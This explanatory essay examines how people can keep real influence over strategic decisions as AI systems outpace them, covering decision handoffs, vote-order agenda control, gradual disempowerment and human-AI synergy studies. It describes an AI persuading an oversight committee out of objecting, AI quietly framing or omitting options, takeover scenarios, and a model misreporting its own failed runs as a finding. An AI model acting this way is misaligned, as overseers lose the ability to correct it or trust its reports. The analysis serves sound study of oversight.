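# Keeping people meaningfully involved when AI systems deliberate faster and better than they do

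## What counts as meaningful involvement in a decision?

AI systems can now do much of the work that comes before a decision, such as collecting evidence, drafting options, comparing them and writing the case for one. A government, army or company that uses them this way can still give a person the final right to approve or refuse. But people are meaningfully involved only if what they think and want changes the outcome, for reasons they understand.

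The question matters most for strategic decisions, which set goals or commit an institution to a course that shapes many later decisions. Examples include a war plan and an AI developer's choice of when to train a more powerful model. Checking an AI system's work for errors is a narrower problem. A doctor who checks an AI reading of an X-ray is trying to establish whether the patient has a fracture, which is a question of fact. A cabinet weighing cheap electricity against dependence on foreign gas is partly working out what the country wants, which it can't do just by checking for errors.

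### A decision in six stages

Deliberation, by one person or a group, is the work of framing a question, finding options, weighing reasons and reaching a decision. The case below is invented, but nothing in it is unusual. An energy ministry must choose a strategy for the next 25 years and gives most of this work to a capable AI system while an official watches.

| Stage | What the AI system does | What the official checks | What a person could do to shape the stage |
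|---|---|---|---|
| Framing the question | Asks for the cheapest reliable power supply by 2050 | The wording fits the minister's instructions | Ask how far the country should rely on imported fuel |
| Gathering evidence | Summarises 4,000 documents | A sample of summaries matches the originals | Hear from towns that would lose a coal plant |
| Generating options | Models several hundred energy mixes and presents three | All three are lawful and feasible | Request a plan built on using much less power |
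| Weighing them | Scores the three on cost, reliability and emissions | The arithmetic is right | Add a criterion or change the weights |
| Deciding | Recommends the highest score | The file is complete, and the minister signs | Pick another option and explain why |
| Reviewing | Compares results with forecasts every year | The figures are accurate | Ask whether the original aim still makes sense |

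The official can complete every check in the third column and find no problems. They have then supervised the whole process, in the sense of watching the system to catch and stop errors or misconduct, but nothing that anyone in the ministry believed or wanted has influenced the strategy. A minister with the opposite priorities would have signed the same document. Adding a second auditor and a larger sample would make the strategy more accurate without making it any more the ministry's own.

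The reverse can also happen. A minister who insists on energy independence at the outset and never looks at the arithmetic has shaped the strategy, but the strategy may be a bad one.

The condition "for reasons they understand" also matters, because a minister who tossed a coin to decide which proposals to veto would change many outcomes without being meaningfully involved in them. A minister who thinks hard and agrees with the system's recommendation is still involved, provided that a different conclusion would have led to a different strategy. Involvement is hard to judge from the files, because a signature looks the same whether or not the minister thought about the decision.

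A person also does not need to take part in all six stages. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set goals that are attainable but not inevitable, and then to achieve them reliably. It holds that people can have control at different levels, so losing control over a detail need not mean losing it over the purpose. On this account, a minister who sets the aims and lets software choose the sites for wind farms is still in control, but a minister whose strategy would have happened anyway is not. Chin and colleagues add that people can lose control without any AI system gaining it. Writers on gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence over economies, cultures and states, share this worry.

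### In, on and out of the loop

Debates about automation, especially autonomous weapons, use different terms. A person is "in the loop" when the system cannot act until that person approves. A person is "on the loop" when the system acts by itself but the person watches and can step in, as an engineer might with software that balances a power grid. A person is "out of the loop" when the system acts and nobody can approve or interrupt it, as with a drone that picks its own targets in combat.

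These labels describe where a person stands in relation to an action, but not whether that person's thinking makes any difference. Lawmakers define human involvement in their own ways and face the same problem. The minister in the table is in the loop, the most demanding of the three arrangements, yet has no influence on the decision. An engineer who is only on the loop may have shaped the grid software's decisions by writing the rules it follows.

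### Handing off trust and handing off decisions

In March 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for its fictional scenario *AI 2027*, posted a draft for comment called *Types of Handoff to AIs*. The draft distinguishes two things that people often confuse. In a trust handoff, people give AI systems enough power that the systems could do grave harm if they chose to. In a decision handoff, people let AI systems decide, openly or in effect, even if somebody still formally approves the decisions.

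Trust handoffs and decision handoffs can both be small. A programmer who has a coding agent write most of a program has handed off some trust, because the agent could have planted security holes that the programmer would never notice. If the programmer also stops choosing how to organise the program, and accepts each suggestion unless it looks absurd within two seconds, they have made a small decision handoff too.

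The draft takes its examples of large handoffs from *AI 2027*. By September 2027, an AI company depends on Agent-4, many thousands of copies of one system, which has helped build the security of its own network and is now designing its successor. Executives still give the orders, but they have handed off trust, because they are probably doomed if Agent-4 is not loyal. The decision handoff comes in the version of the story that ends better. In July 2028, the American government relies on Safer-4, a system instructed to obey an Oversight Committee. Safer-4 negotiates a complex treaty with its Chinese counterpart and puts it into effect, and the committee raises no objection. Its members used to object, but each time the system patiently explained why they were wrong and persuaded them, so their objections only caused delay.

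No one has overruled the committee, and perhaps no one ever would. The draft compares this to a child king with a trusted Grand Vizier. The king's word is law, but an outsider who wants to know whether the kingdom will invade its neighbour, ban a new religion or reform its taxes should study the vizier's mind and mostly ignore the king's. The proposed test for a decision handoff is whether an outsider trying to predict the outcome should study the person or the AI.

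This is a good test, but it can mislead if the vizier is a devoted servant who learns what the king wants and carries it out. The outsider would still do best to study the vizier, who knows both the king's wishes and how to meet them, even though the king's wishes decide what happens. A safer test is whether the kingdom would have taken a different course if the king had wanted something else. It would have under a devoted vizier, but not under a domineering one.

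The Oversight Committee is a harder case than the previous two. If its members had wanted a different treaty, they would have said so, and Safer-4 would have talked them out of it. Whether they lost anything depends on whether Safer-4's explanations were sound or only persuasive, and the two would feel the same to the members.

The draft treats a decision handoff as a strong hint that a trust handoff has already taken place. It takes some effort to imagine AI systems making all the important decisions under safeguards so good that they could never seize power. It is easy to imagine the trust handoff coming first. In the story's darker ending, for example, the point of no return comes around September 2027, but chief executives and politicians go on arguing and issuing orders for months afterwards, and the AI systems obey those orders.

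Trustworthiness does not settle who should decide, either. The draft compares this to a nonprofit board hiring a chief executive. A candidate might be honest, follow every instruction and leave quietly when dismissed, but still be the wrong choice because their values or appetite for risk would lead the organisation in a direction the board does not want. Similarly, an energy ministry could have good reason not to let an AI system choose the country's aims, even if the system never lies to it.

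### Can anyone say when a handoff has happened?

One commenter on the draft called both concepts slippery. The AI Futures Project writes that an ideal world might permanently avoid a trust handoff by having AI systems monitor one another. But the draft's list of forms a trust handoff can take includes diverse AI systems from different companies all monitoring each other, so it is unclear whether such an arrangement is a handoff or a way of avoiding one. The commenter feared that people would exploit this ambiguity without noticing. They could claim that a reckless handoff is inevitable and, when challenged, fall back on the much weaker claim that an automated economy would be at risk if every AI system in it suddenly conspired.

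The commenter pointed out that human society already fits the weak description. A company's employees could destroy it if they all decided to, and workers as a class could expropriate shareholders, yet hardly anyone would say that shareholders have "handed off trust" to the working class. People are also unlikely to make a decision that feels like handing off trust at the time. The commenter preferred to ask how much oversight there is, how good the checks and balances are, and how much power is concentrated in one AI system rather than spread across several competing ones.

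The author of the reply from the project's side said the comparison with workers had left them "somewhat dissatisfied" with the proposed terms and looking for alternatives. The author denied that the concepts were unfalsifiable but agreed that it would be nice if they were easier to measure. *Types of Handoff to AIs* itself describes both handoffs as matters of degree and treats them as events only for ease of communication. The commenter then made a narrower complaint, that without a line between handoff and no handoff, nobody can show that a forecast of a handoff by a given date was wrong.

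That complaint is a stronger objection to trust handoff, which depends on what AI systems could do if they tried, than to decision handoff, which depends on what happens to people's views in practice. A ministry can go back through its files and count how often an official's opinion changed a proposal, though the count will be imperfect because a system that anticipates the minister's wishes will leave few changes to find.

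Another commenter suggested that a decision handoff can begin well before the moment of decision. A president who makes every choice personally, but bases those choices on briefings Agent-4 has written, may be experiencing a "decision handoff in disguise", which the commenter called an epistemic handoff. In the table's terms, the president has kept the fifth stage but given up the second.

### How far AI has outpaced people by December 2026

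People can fall behind AI systems in speed, volume or quality, and each causes a different problem. If a system is only faster, a ministry with no deadline can take the time to read what it produces. A ministry facing several hundred modelled strategies cannot read them all however long it waits, so someone or something has to choose which ones it sees. Superior quality is the most awkward problem, because an official who overrules a system with reliably better judgement will usually make the strategy worse, even by the official's own standards. The Oversight Committee believed it had reached that point.

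The best evidence on speed comes from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which tested how well AI models choose experiments on eight open-ended problems in AI research. Each problem allowed up to 40 hours on a single high-end chip. The model or human expert decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while a separate coding agent carried them out, so programming skill did not count. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 used chip time 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt at each problem (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), from a pool of 24 experts working without AI help. Among leading models, this efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025; before that, doubling took 14 months. Writing speed is rising too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, quotes Anthropic's figure of up to 30% faster output than the previous version,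 and notes that customers can pay double to make output another 2.5 times as fast.

AI systems can do a large volume of work because each attempt is inexpensive. Jaffe and Sherburn put the average cost of an attempt at $282 for Opus 5.5 and $9,123 for an expert, so one human attempt costs as much as about thirty from the model. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an estimate that nearly two billion AI agents could soon be at work, though this is an upper bound that assumes they run on cheap models.

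The record on quality is mixed. *TasteVal* separately measures how good the final result was, regardless of how long it took. This measure has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. The researchers sorted 540 of the models' final submissions by originality and found none with a component that was new to the literature, but the human experts produced none either. The experts were better at judging results. The strongest of them first measured how much scores varied by chance and then ignored any improvement smaller than that, whereas Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check this variation.

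Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has tested models on its own staff's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the October round, in which models had one attempt at each of 11 tasks in five areas, with roughly the context a new employee would get and no human help. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the top models, Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, which they count as a failure because Epoch would have sent back the work on every task. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models it was studying. In November, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the two at the top of Epoch's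 index of AI capabilities, and again none met the standard.

On other tests of paid work, AI agents still score low but are improving quickly. When the Remote Labor Index launched, the best agent matched a paid professional on 2.5% of its real freelance projects. Fable 5 later managed 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, judges the newer Fable 5.2 "almost" as good as most experts at most intellectual work on a computer, but still well behind people in important parts of many tasks.

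None of these tests involved a strategic decision. The closest, *TasteVal*, used a clear score, which strategic decisions lack. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of their problems, the efficiency of the two models they tried fell by roughly half, though with so few problems the drop could be due to chance. They also did not measure how well the models choose which problems are worth solving. An energy ministry has to make that choice first, and it gets no score for its strategy until years later, if ever. If it let an AI system frame the question in December 2026, it would be giving up the stage where there is least evidence that the system does better.

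## How can people keep the final say and still lose influence?

People who lose influence to an AI system usually keep their titles and still sign the decisions, so titles are a poor guide to who decides. If an AI system began framing an energy ministry's questions, for example, the ministry would probably not announce it. In Albania, by contrast, the AI system received the title. In September 2025 the prime minister, Edi Rama, named an AI assistant called Diella as minister for public procurement, the buying that a government does from private companies. A politician still had to answer for the system, because the president's decree made Rama responsible for setting up the virtual minister and for how it works. Finding out who really decides Albanian contracts would require knowing who writes the criteria for comparing bids, who can change them, and whether anyone reviews the losing bids.

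The energy ministry has the reverse arrangement, where a person has the title but software may be making the choice. This can happen through agenda control, speed, volume, and competition that penalises whoever waits for people.

### Choosing the options and their order

Agenda control is power over which options reach the decision-maker, and in what order. *The autonomy paradox* (2026), a World Economic Forum opinion article by technology executive Tony Bader, gives everyday examples. A recruiter reads a shortlist, a credit officer reads a risk score, and a procurement director reads a ranked list of suppliers. Each approves the final decision, but software has already determined what they look at first and what they never see. When the deadline is close and challenging the software takes extra work, going along with it becomes routine, even without automation bias. The article doesn't measure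 how often this happens.

The order in which people vote on options can matter as much as which options are on the list. Suppose three ministers must choose between a nuclear programme (A), offshore wind (B) and imported gas (C), and an AI system sets the order of the votes. The first minister ranks the options ABC, the second BCA and the third CAB. They vote on two options first, then on the winner against the third. Two of the three ministers prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so every option loses to one of the others. The system can therefore produce any result by holding that option back until the second vote.

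| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| B against C | B | B against A | A |
| C against A | C | C against B | B |
| A against B | A | A against C | C |

The ministers vote honestly, every vote in the table is decided two to one, and nobody has told them anything false. In the first row, the second minister ends up with the option they like least. That minister could prevent this by voting for C in the first round, because C would then beat A. But a system that accounted for tactical voting would choose a different order. If all three ministers vote tactically, the three orders still produce three different results.

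The trick only works when the group's preferences run in a circle like this. If two ministers share a first choice, that option wins in any order. Such circles seem to be rare in real elections, but they are harder to avoid when options differ in several ways at once, as energy strategies do in cost, security and emissions. Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 that when voters judge options on several such dimensions, and each prefers whatever lies closest to their own ideal, there is usually no option that beats all the others. Some sequence of majority votes can then lead to almost any policy. A committee clerk would struggle to find that sequence, but a system that has modelled several hundred energy mixes might be able to find it.

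Leaving an option out is a cruder method, and it works even when preferences don't form a circle. If two ministers would put offshore wind first but it never appears on the list, they will choose between nuclear and gas and may be content with the choice. In *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Benjamin Boudreaux, a policy researcher at the American research institute RAND, calls agenda control the subtlest way to lose influence, because people would not know about the options an AI system had excluded.

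### RAND's model of lost influence

In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) try to make such losses measurable using social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn individual preferences into a joint decision. Their central concept is the decisive coalition, a group whose shared preference settles the outcome whatever everyone else prefers. A decisive coalition is minimal if removing any one member would make it no longer decisive.

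The model has three metrics: how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them. It also has three pathways by which people lose influence: human disenfranchisement, in which fewer people have a role in the decision; AI enfranchisement, in which AI systems gain decision-making power of their own; and agenda control.

A board of five people that decides by majority illustrates the metrics. Any three members can decide a vote, so there are ten minimal coalitions, all made up of people. If AI systems take over two of the five seats, there are still ten minimal coalitions of three, but only one consists entirely of people. The number and size of the coalitions haven't changed, so only the metric for membership shows the loss. If the board instead keeps its five people and adds two AI seats, a majority takes four votes out of seven, and five of the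 35 minimal coalitions are all human.

Moon and Boudreaux identify a formal end state in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. If that coalition is one AI system, no agreement among people can change anything. But the description also fits a jury that must be unanimous, where the only decisive coalition is the whole jury. Whether the end state is alarming therefore depends on the third metric, which shows whether the coalition includes any people. Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might never get out of this end state: the AI systems would have to choose to give power back, people might have lost the skills to use it, and removing AI from so many institutions would be costly and complicated. Moon and Boudreaux therefore advise organisations to test whether they could restore human decision-making.

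The metrics don't capture the AI system's influence over the three ministers, even though agenda control is one of the model's own pathways. Any two ministers are decisive, so there are three minimal coalitions of two, all human. Those figures are the same in every row of the table, although the AI system picks the energy policy. Counting the system as a fourth participant would not help, because it has power only when the ministers are divided in a particular way. It can't impose gas on two ministers who both put wind first, so it is never decisive in the strict sense.

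An omitted option is easier to catch in principle. If two ministers both want wind power and cannot get it, they are no longer decisive for that choice. But an auditor would notice this only if wind power were on the auditor's list of options, and that list may have come from the same system.

Boudreaux also suggests tracking simpler trends, such as how often people override an AI recommendation, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision the system handles. The three ministers would pass all these checks, because they have plenty of time, the system only arranges votes, and it makes no recommendation they could override. A better test would be to shuffle the order of votes, or have a separate team draw up the options, and see whether the outcome changes. Moon and Boudreaux do call for tests of when AI systems shape the alternatives that reach people. RAND is developing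 "agency audits" to assess how each new model affects human decision-making.

### When decisions come too fast

Agenda control can work even on people who have all the time they want, but speed removes people from the moment of decision. Annett and Giordano (2026) describe this for armed forces in *Losing the Loop*, which divides military AI into five levels of autonomy. Both work at the National Defense University, which trains senior American officers and officials.

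| Level | What the system does | Where human judgement comes in |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Assistive | Gathers data, finds patterns, makes recommendations | A person weighs the evidence and decides |
| 2. Advisory | Ranks options and predicts their results | A person decides, but the ranking has already shaped how they see the problem |
| 3. Supervisory autonomy | Carries out limited tasks and adjusts as it goes | A person watches and can step in |
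| 4. Conditional autonomy | Selects and carries out actions within defined missions | People design and authorise the system in advance |
| 5. High autonomy | Adapts and directs itself in complex environments | People test the system beforehand and set limits in doctrine |

On this account, as autonomy increases, human judgement moves from the moment of action into the design of the system and the policy for using it. At level 1, an officer who sees an unidentified aircraft approaching can ask whether it might be an airliner with a broken transponder. At level 5, someone must have anticipated the broken transponder months earlier and written a rule for it. Annett and Giordano argue that people also lose the delays that used to force them to pause and reflect. They say that military intelligence systems have already narrowed people's options before any human review begins, though they give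 no figures.

People can stay meaningfully involved by exercising their judgement in advance, when a system is designed. This works for the engineer who writes a power grid's rules because most faults on a grid resemble earlier ones. It suits strategic decisions less well because they tend to arise in situations that nobody foresaw. Strategic decisions also seldom need an answer within seconds, so speed threatens them more indirectly. Two countries' automated defences could respond to each other so quickly that the choice between escalating and backing down has mostly gone by the time a cabinet meets. Chin and colleagues list too little reaction time among the ways to lose control, and in this case the cabinet would keep its formal powers but have no time to use them.

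Annett and Giordano propose a command model called SYNTHComm to keep people involved. It requires human approval at set points of escalation, outputs that people can inspect, and decision logs that they can audit. Commanders would adjust the level of autonomy to the mission, involving people more when the risk is high and allowing more autonomy when time is short. The model does not settle what to do when the risk is high and time is short, as in a missile attack. An enemy can also push people out of the other side's decisions by speeding up its own operations, which makes more of those decisions urgent.

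### When there is too much to read

Even without a deadline, reading speed limits how much a person can review. At 250 words a minute, without pausing to think, a person reads 15,000 words an hour, or about 30 pages of 500 words. If a ministry runs 100 AI agents and each writes ten pages an hour, a modest assumption for current systems, one person would need more than four eight-hour days to read the 1,000 pages they produce in an hour. The 4,000 documents in the energy ministry's file would take about 33 working weeks to read if they averaged ten pages each.

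More readers would help, but keeping up with those 100 agents would take 33 people who did nothing else. A ministry can read a sample instead, but a sample good enough to check accuracy will probably miss the one document that would have changed the minister's mind. The remaining option is to have an AI system read everything and report what matters, which gives that system control of the agenda.

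Ministers have always relied on civil servants' summaries instead of reading the whole file. But somebody had read each part of it, and the minister could call that person in and ask what the summary left out. If AI systems produce 1,000 new pages an hour, there may be no such person. A long document also used to be a rough sign that somebody cared enough to write it. An AI system can produce another 50 pages of argument for its preferred option with almost no human effort, while an official who disagrees has to answer them by hand or ask another AI system to do so.

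### When waiting for people costs too much

An institution could respond to all this by capping the number of pages, demanding options from several sources and giving people a month to think, but it would risk falling behind faster competitors. Suppose two shipping companies use equally good AI systems to choose new routes. One acts on each recommendation at once, while the other has its board discuss each one for two weeks. If the board changes one recommendation in fifty, it delays fifty decisions to change one, and the change may not be an improvement. The board might sensibly cut its review to a day, and later discuss only the cases that the system marks as unusual. The Oversight Committee in *AI 2027* stopped objecting for much the same reason.

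*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this pressure acts on both companies and states and penalises those that keep people in the process. Boudreaux makes a similar point about individual choices. Each decision to delegate can make sense, but thousands or millions of them can leave no human really deciding anything. A government can ease the pressure on companies by imposing the same delay on all of them, so that none gains by skipping it. States have no authority above them to do this, so they would need to reach an agreement.

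### Why institutions have served people

Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve people partly because people have explicit control over them, such as through voting and consumer choice, and partly because institutions have needed people in order to function. A state needs workers to tax, soldiers to fight and officials to carry out its orders, and all of them can refuse. Companies need employees and customers, and cultures need people to create them and pass them on. If AI systems do this work instead, a government that ignores its citizens has much less to lose.

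The closest existing parallel is the rentier state, which lives on income from a resource such as oil. It depends less on taxing its people's work, so it has less reason to look after their health and education or listen to their opinions. A state funded by revenue from automated companies would be in a similar position. Kulveit and colleagues add that losses in one area make losses in others more likely. People with less economic power have less say in politics, and human participation could come to be seen as a nuisance in a culture produced largely by AI systems. Voters might still elect a government throughout, just as a minister still signs the energy strategy.

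*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on holding AI agents liable through companies with human owners, answers the worry about disempowerment by noting that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. People would keep those formal powers, but Kulveit and colleagues doubt that their votes would still change anything. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes delegation from permanent disempowerment. People routinely delegate decisions while keeping ways to alter the objectives and the rules. They are permanently disempowered only if they lose that influence and have no realistic means of getting it back. By this standard, a country that leaves its energy planning to AI but could still vote to change the plan's aims has not been disempowered.

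A second reply is that people would resist. Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out resistance, conflict and collective action. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to win rules on the use of AI. Many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may find it easier to organise than the textile workers did. Jedlička also doubts that the outcome would be the same everywhere, since the European Union protects workers more strongly than the United States does, and China's ruling party tightly controls how companies deploy AI.

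This is a fair criticism of any forecast in which nobody objects, but it is less reassuring about the mechanisms above. Jedlička grants that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived and that current protests are too small to halt the spread of AI. He also expects people whose livelihoods depend on AI to form a rival bloc in its defence. And people resist losses they can see, as weavers did when the power loom threatened their work, whereas a minister who is never shown an option has no reason to protest about its absence.

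Tom Davidson raises a different objection in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, his rough notes on the paper. He accepts that people's labour may lose its value but points out that people would still own the companies, machines and land. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to human owners, and if they do earn, governments can tax them. Since a small fraction of people own most capital, he expects a few people to end up with power, rather than no one. He finds it hard to see how the leaders of the United States, China and the main AI companies could lose power too, unless their AI systems were misaligned, meaning they pursued aims nobody had intended. Truthful AI advisers would warn these leaders, who are few enough to reach an agreement. He guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe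 caused by misaligned AI.

Kulveit replied that people can keep formal power while losing real power. The British tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, descends from the customs collectors of around the 13th century. The king once had a large say in what they collected and could spend the money. Officials still collect taxes in the king's name, but the king now has almost no say. Kulveit also asked whom a government's AI systems would be aligned to. If they serve the state as an institution, its leaders will end up rubber-stamping decisions. If they serve the president personally, the country is turning from a republic into a dictatorship, and officials and citizens would resist.

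Another commenter objected that British kings did not lose power smoothly. Charles I was executed after defying Parliament, James II lost his throne, and later monarchs yielded knowing what had happened to those two. That looks more like a violent takeover followed by surrender than a gradual loss of power. The commenter conceded that persuasion played some part, because kings and aristocrats read the best writers of their day, many of whom were commoners arguing for more power to the people. AI systems that produce most of what people read could have a similar effect.

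The point about ownership is also weaker than it looks. A worker who loses their savings can earn more, but a pensioner who loses a pension may have nothing to fall back on. People who live entirely on investments or state payments are in the pensioner's position, and depend on a government that no longer needs their work. One of the paper's co-authors suggested that some leaders might knowingly accept a bargain in which they are rich and powerful for a hundred years and their AI systems then take over. Any leader who refused would risk falling behind those who accepted.

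Davidson tried to build the strongest case against his own position. In his scenario, companies know how to make truthful AI systems but sell flattering ones because customers and governments prefer them, so nobody warns the leaders in time. He found this coherent and more convincing than he had expected, but still unlikely, partly because the companies' staff would want truthful systems.

Both sides argue from examples of kings and oil states and from guesses about future markets, so neither can show that the other is wrong. Davidson's objection counts against the claim that everyone would lose influence. But on his account, most of the people who now vote, sit on boards or work in ministries could still lose theirs to the few who own and direct the AI systems.

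## When does a person improve on the AI's own decision?

A shipping company whose board reviews an AI system's routes could test whether the board's changes help by comparing the routes it approved with those the system would have chosen alone. Researchers have made similar comparisons in well over a hundred experiments, mostly on smaller tasks such as reading X-rays or answering exam questions.

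There are two standards for judging how well a person and an AI work together. Augmentation means that the person performs better with the AI than alone. Synergy means that the pair performs better than either would alone. If a clerk sorts 70% of invoices correctly without help and 85% with an AI assistant, that is augmentation. If the assistant would have sorted 90% correctly by itself, there is no synergy, and the company would make fewer mistakes without the clerk. Augmentation can be enough for a hospital that must by law have a doctor decide, but an organisation that is free to choose who decides needs to know whether there is synergy.

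### The evidence from experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, describe a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many studies) that AI agents carry out and keep up to date. The run of 26 October 2026 covers 1,955 effect sizes from 420 peer-reviewed papers, all on generative AI. On average, people working with AI outperformed people working alone (g = 0.53, 95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.61). Only 171 comparisons, from 54 experiments, also tested the AI alone. In those, people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the person alone and the AI alone (g = −0.35, −0.52 to −0.18).

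The measure, Hedges' g, is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, the typical spread of scores within a group. It includes a small correction because small samples tend to exaggerate differences. If unaided people average 60 marks on a test with a standard deviation of 10, an effect of 0.53 means people with AI average 65.3. If marks follow a bell curve, the average assisted person beats about 70% of unaided people. An effect of −0.35 means scoring 3.5 marks below the better performer.

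The same researchers had found this pattern before, in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The average effect of combining people with AI was 0.64 compared with people alone, and −0.23 compared with whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, point out that most of those experiments predate today's leading language models and often used simple classifiers. That was a good reason to doubt whether the result still held, but *AutoAnalysis* reaches the same conclusion from an almost entirely different set of studies.

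The clearest predictor of synergy in the 2024 data was which of the two was stronger alone. When the person was, the pair beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was, the pair fell short of it (g = −0.54). One team ran the same experiment on several tasks, with an AI system that was right 73% of the time on both of these:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
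| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when the AI is wrong. For example, someone who can hardly tell a fake review from a real one has little basis for deciding which of the AI's verdicts to reject. In *AutoAnalysis*, people gained more from AI help when the AI was better at the task than they were. So an AI system tends to help people most on the tasks where they can add least to its decisions.

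The type of task also matters. The 2024 analysis separated decision tasks, in which people choose from a fixed set of options, from creation tasks, in which they produce open-ended work such as a text or an image. Pairs showed a loss on decisions (g = −0.27) and an apparent gain on creation (g = 0.19), though the gain rests on only 34 effect sizes and could be due to chance. In *AutoAnalysis*, the AI was much better than people at decision tasks but only about as good at creation tasks, which may explain the difference. Much of an energy ministry's deliberation, such as framing the question and thinking of options, is closer to creation than to choosing from a list.

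The third factor is the division of labour. In more than 95% of the set-ups in the 2024 analysis, the AI gave its view on the whole question and a person then made the final decision. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance. *AutoAnalysis* finds both more augmentation and more synergy where people and AI split the work. If that holds up, a minister might add more by setting the criteria and leaving the modelling to the system than by approving a finished strategy.

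These three patterns are weaker evidence than the headline averages. Vaccaro and colleagues tested each feature separately, although experiments that split the work may also differ in other ways. They also made no correction for running many tests, so the link between division of labour and synergy (p = 0.031) could easily be due to chance. The averages have limits too. About 94% of the variation among the synergy results reflects real differences between experiments, so the average of −0.35 is a poor guide to any particular workplace. Removing eight unusual experiments shrinks it to −0.20. Smaller experiments also reported larger benefits for people, which can happen when disappointing small studies go unpublished. The AI agents may also have made mistakes, though an audit agent built on another company's model agreed with 90% of a sample of their first-round choices of papers.

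Some pairs do achieve synergy. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), participants decided how much stock to order. Those who saw both a standard planning algorithm's recommendation and a language model's advice scored about 10% higher than the better of two alternatives: people with only the algorithm, and the language model with the algorithm but no person.

### Overrides that help and overrides that hurt

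Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, study cases where the person and the AI disagree to find out how a particular pair does better or worse than the AI alone. Suppose a question has two possible answers, the AI is more accurate than the person overall, and the pair always keeps an answer they agree on. The pair's decision then differs from the AI's only when the person overrides it. Each correct override fixes an AI error, and each mistaken one replaces a right answer with a wrong one. The pair is therefore more accurate than the AI exactly when more than half of the overrides are right. The person can meet this condition while being less accurate than the AI overall.

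Campagner and colleagues applied this to seven clinical studies in which doctors made a diagnosis, saw advice from a real or simulated AI system, and then gave a final answer. Three of the seven showed synergy. In the knee-scan study, the AI alone was right 80% of the time, and doctors using it were right 77% of the time. The doctors overrode the AI 440 times and were right in 202 of those cases (46%). In the spinal X-ray study, the doctors overrode the AI 54 times and were right 45 times. Their accuracy with the AI was 88%, compared with 79% for the doctors alone and 78% for the AI alone.

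The published counts also show how well the doctors chose when to override the AI. When the doctor and the AI disagreed over a knee scan, the doctor's first answer was right 44% of the time. The doctors' overrides were right 46% of the time, so overriding the AI at every disagreement would have worked almost as well. In the X-ray study, the doctor's first answer was right in 52% of disagreements, but 83% of overrides were correct. Those doctors could tell when to override the AI, but the study had only seven doctors and 12 X-rays, so this may not hold elsewhere.

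In all four studies without synergy, the AI was more accurate than the doctors. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI system discourages the corrections that would make people useful. A simpler explanation is that a stronger system makes fewer errors, so when it disagrees with a person, the person is more likely to be wrong.

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) tested 416 people on 3,957 questions related to AI oversight, such as whether an AI agent's plan is unsafe or whether a model is lying. By majority vote, groups of three people were right on 62.5% of the questions, while Anthropic's Sonnet model was right on 65.3%. The people were right and the model wrong on 12.7% of the questions, and the reverse was true on 15.5%. Overriding the model only when it was wrong and the people were right would therefore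 have raised its score to 78%. Pairing the model with a second AI model was less useful than pairing it with the human group, because two models make more of the same mistakes.

Nobody has found a reliable way to know whether to believe the person or the AI. Shi and colleagues tried following whichever was more confident, and asking people only when the model was unsure. Across 260 set-ups, the best rule for each set-up still scored, on average, 0.3 percentage points below the better of the person or the AI alone. AI assistance made people less likely to correct the model's errors. An earlier study, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), gained only 0.4 points over an AI that was right 68.9% of the time. The model was about as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones, so its confidence was little help in deciding when to consult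 a person.

### A model of double counting

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) explains how a person who receives AI advice can do worse on average than the AI, even though they have at least as much information as the AI gave them and so should do no worse. In the paper's model, someone estimates an unknown quantity, such as how much electricity a country will need in 2050. The loss is the square of the error, so large errors count much more than small ones.

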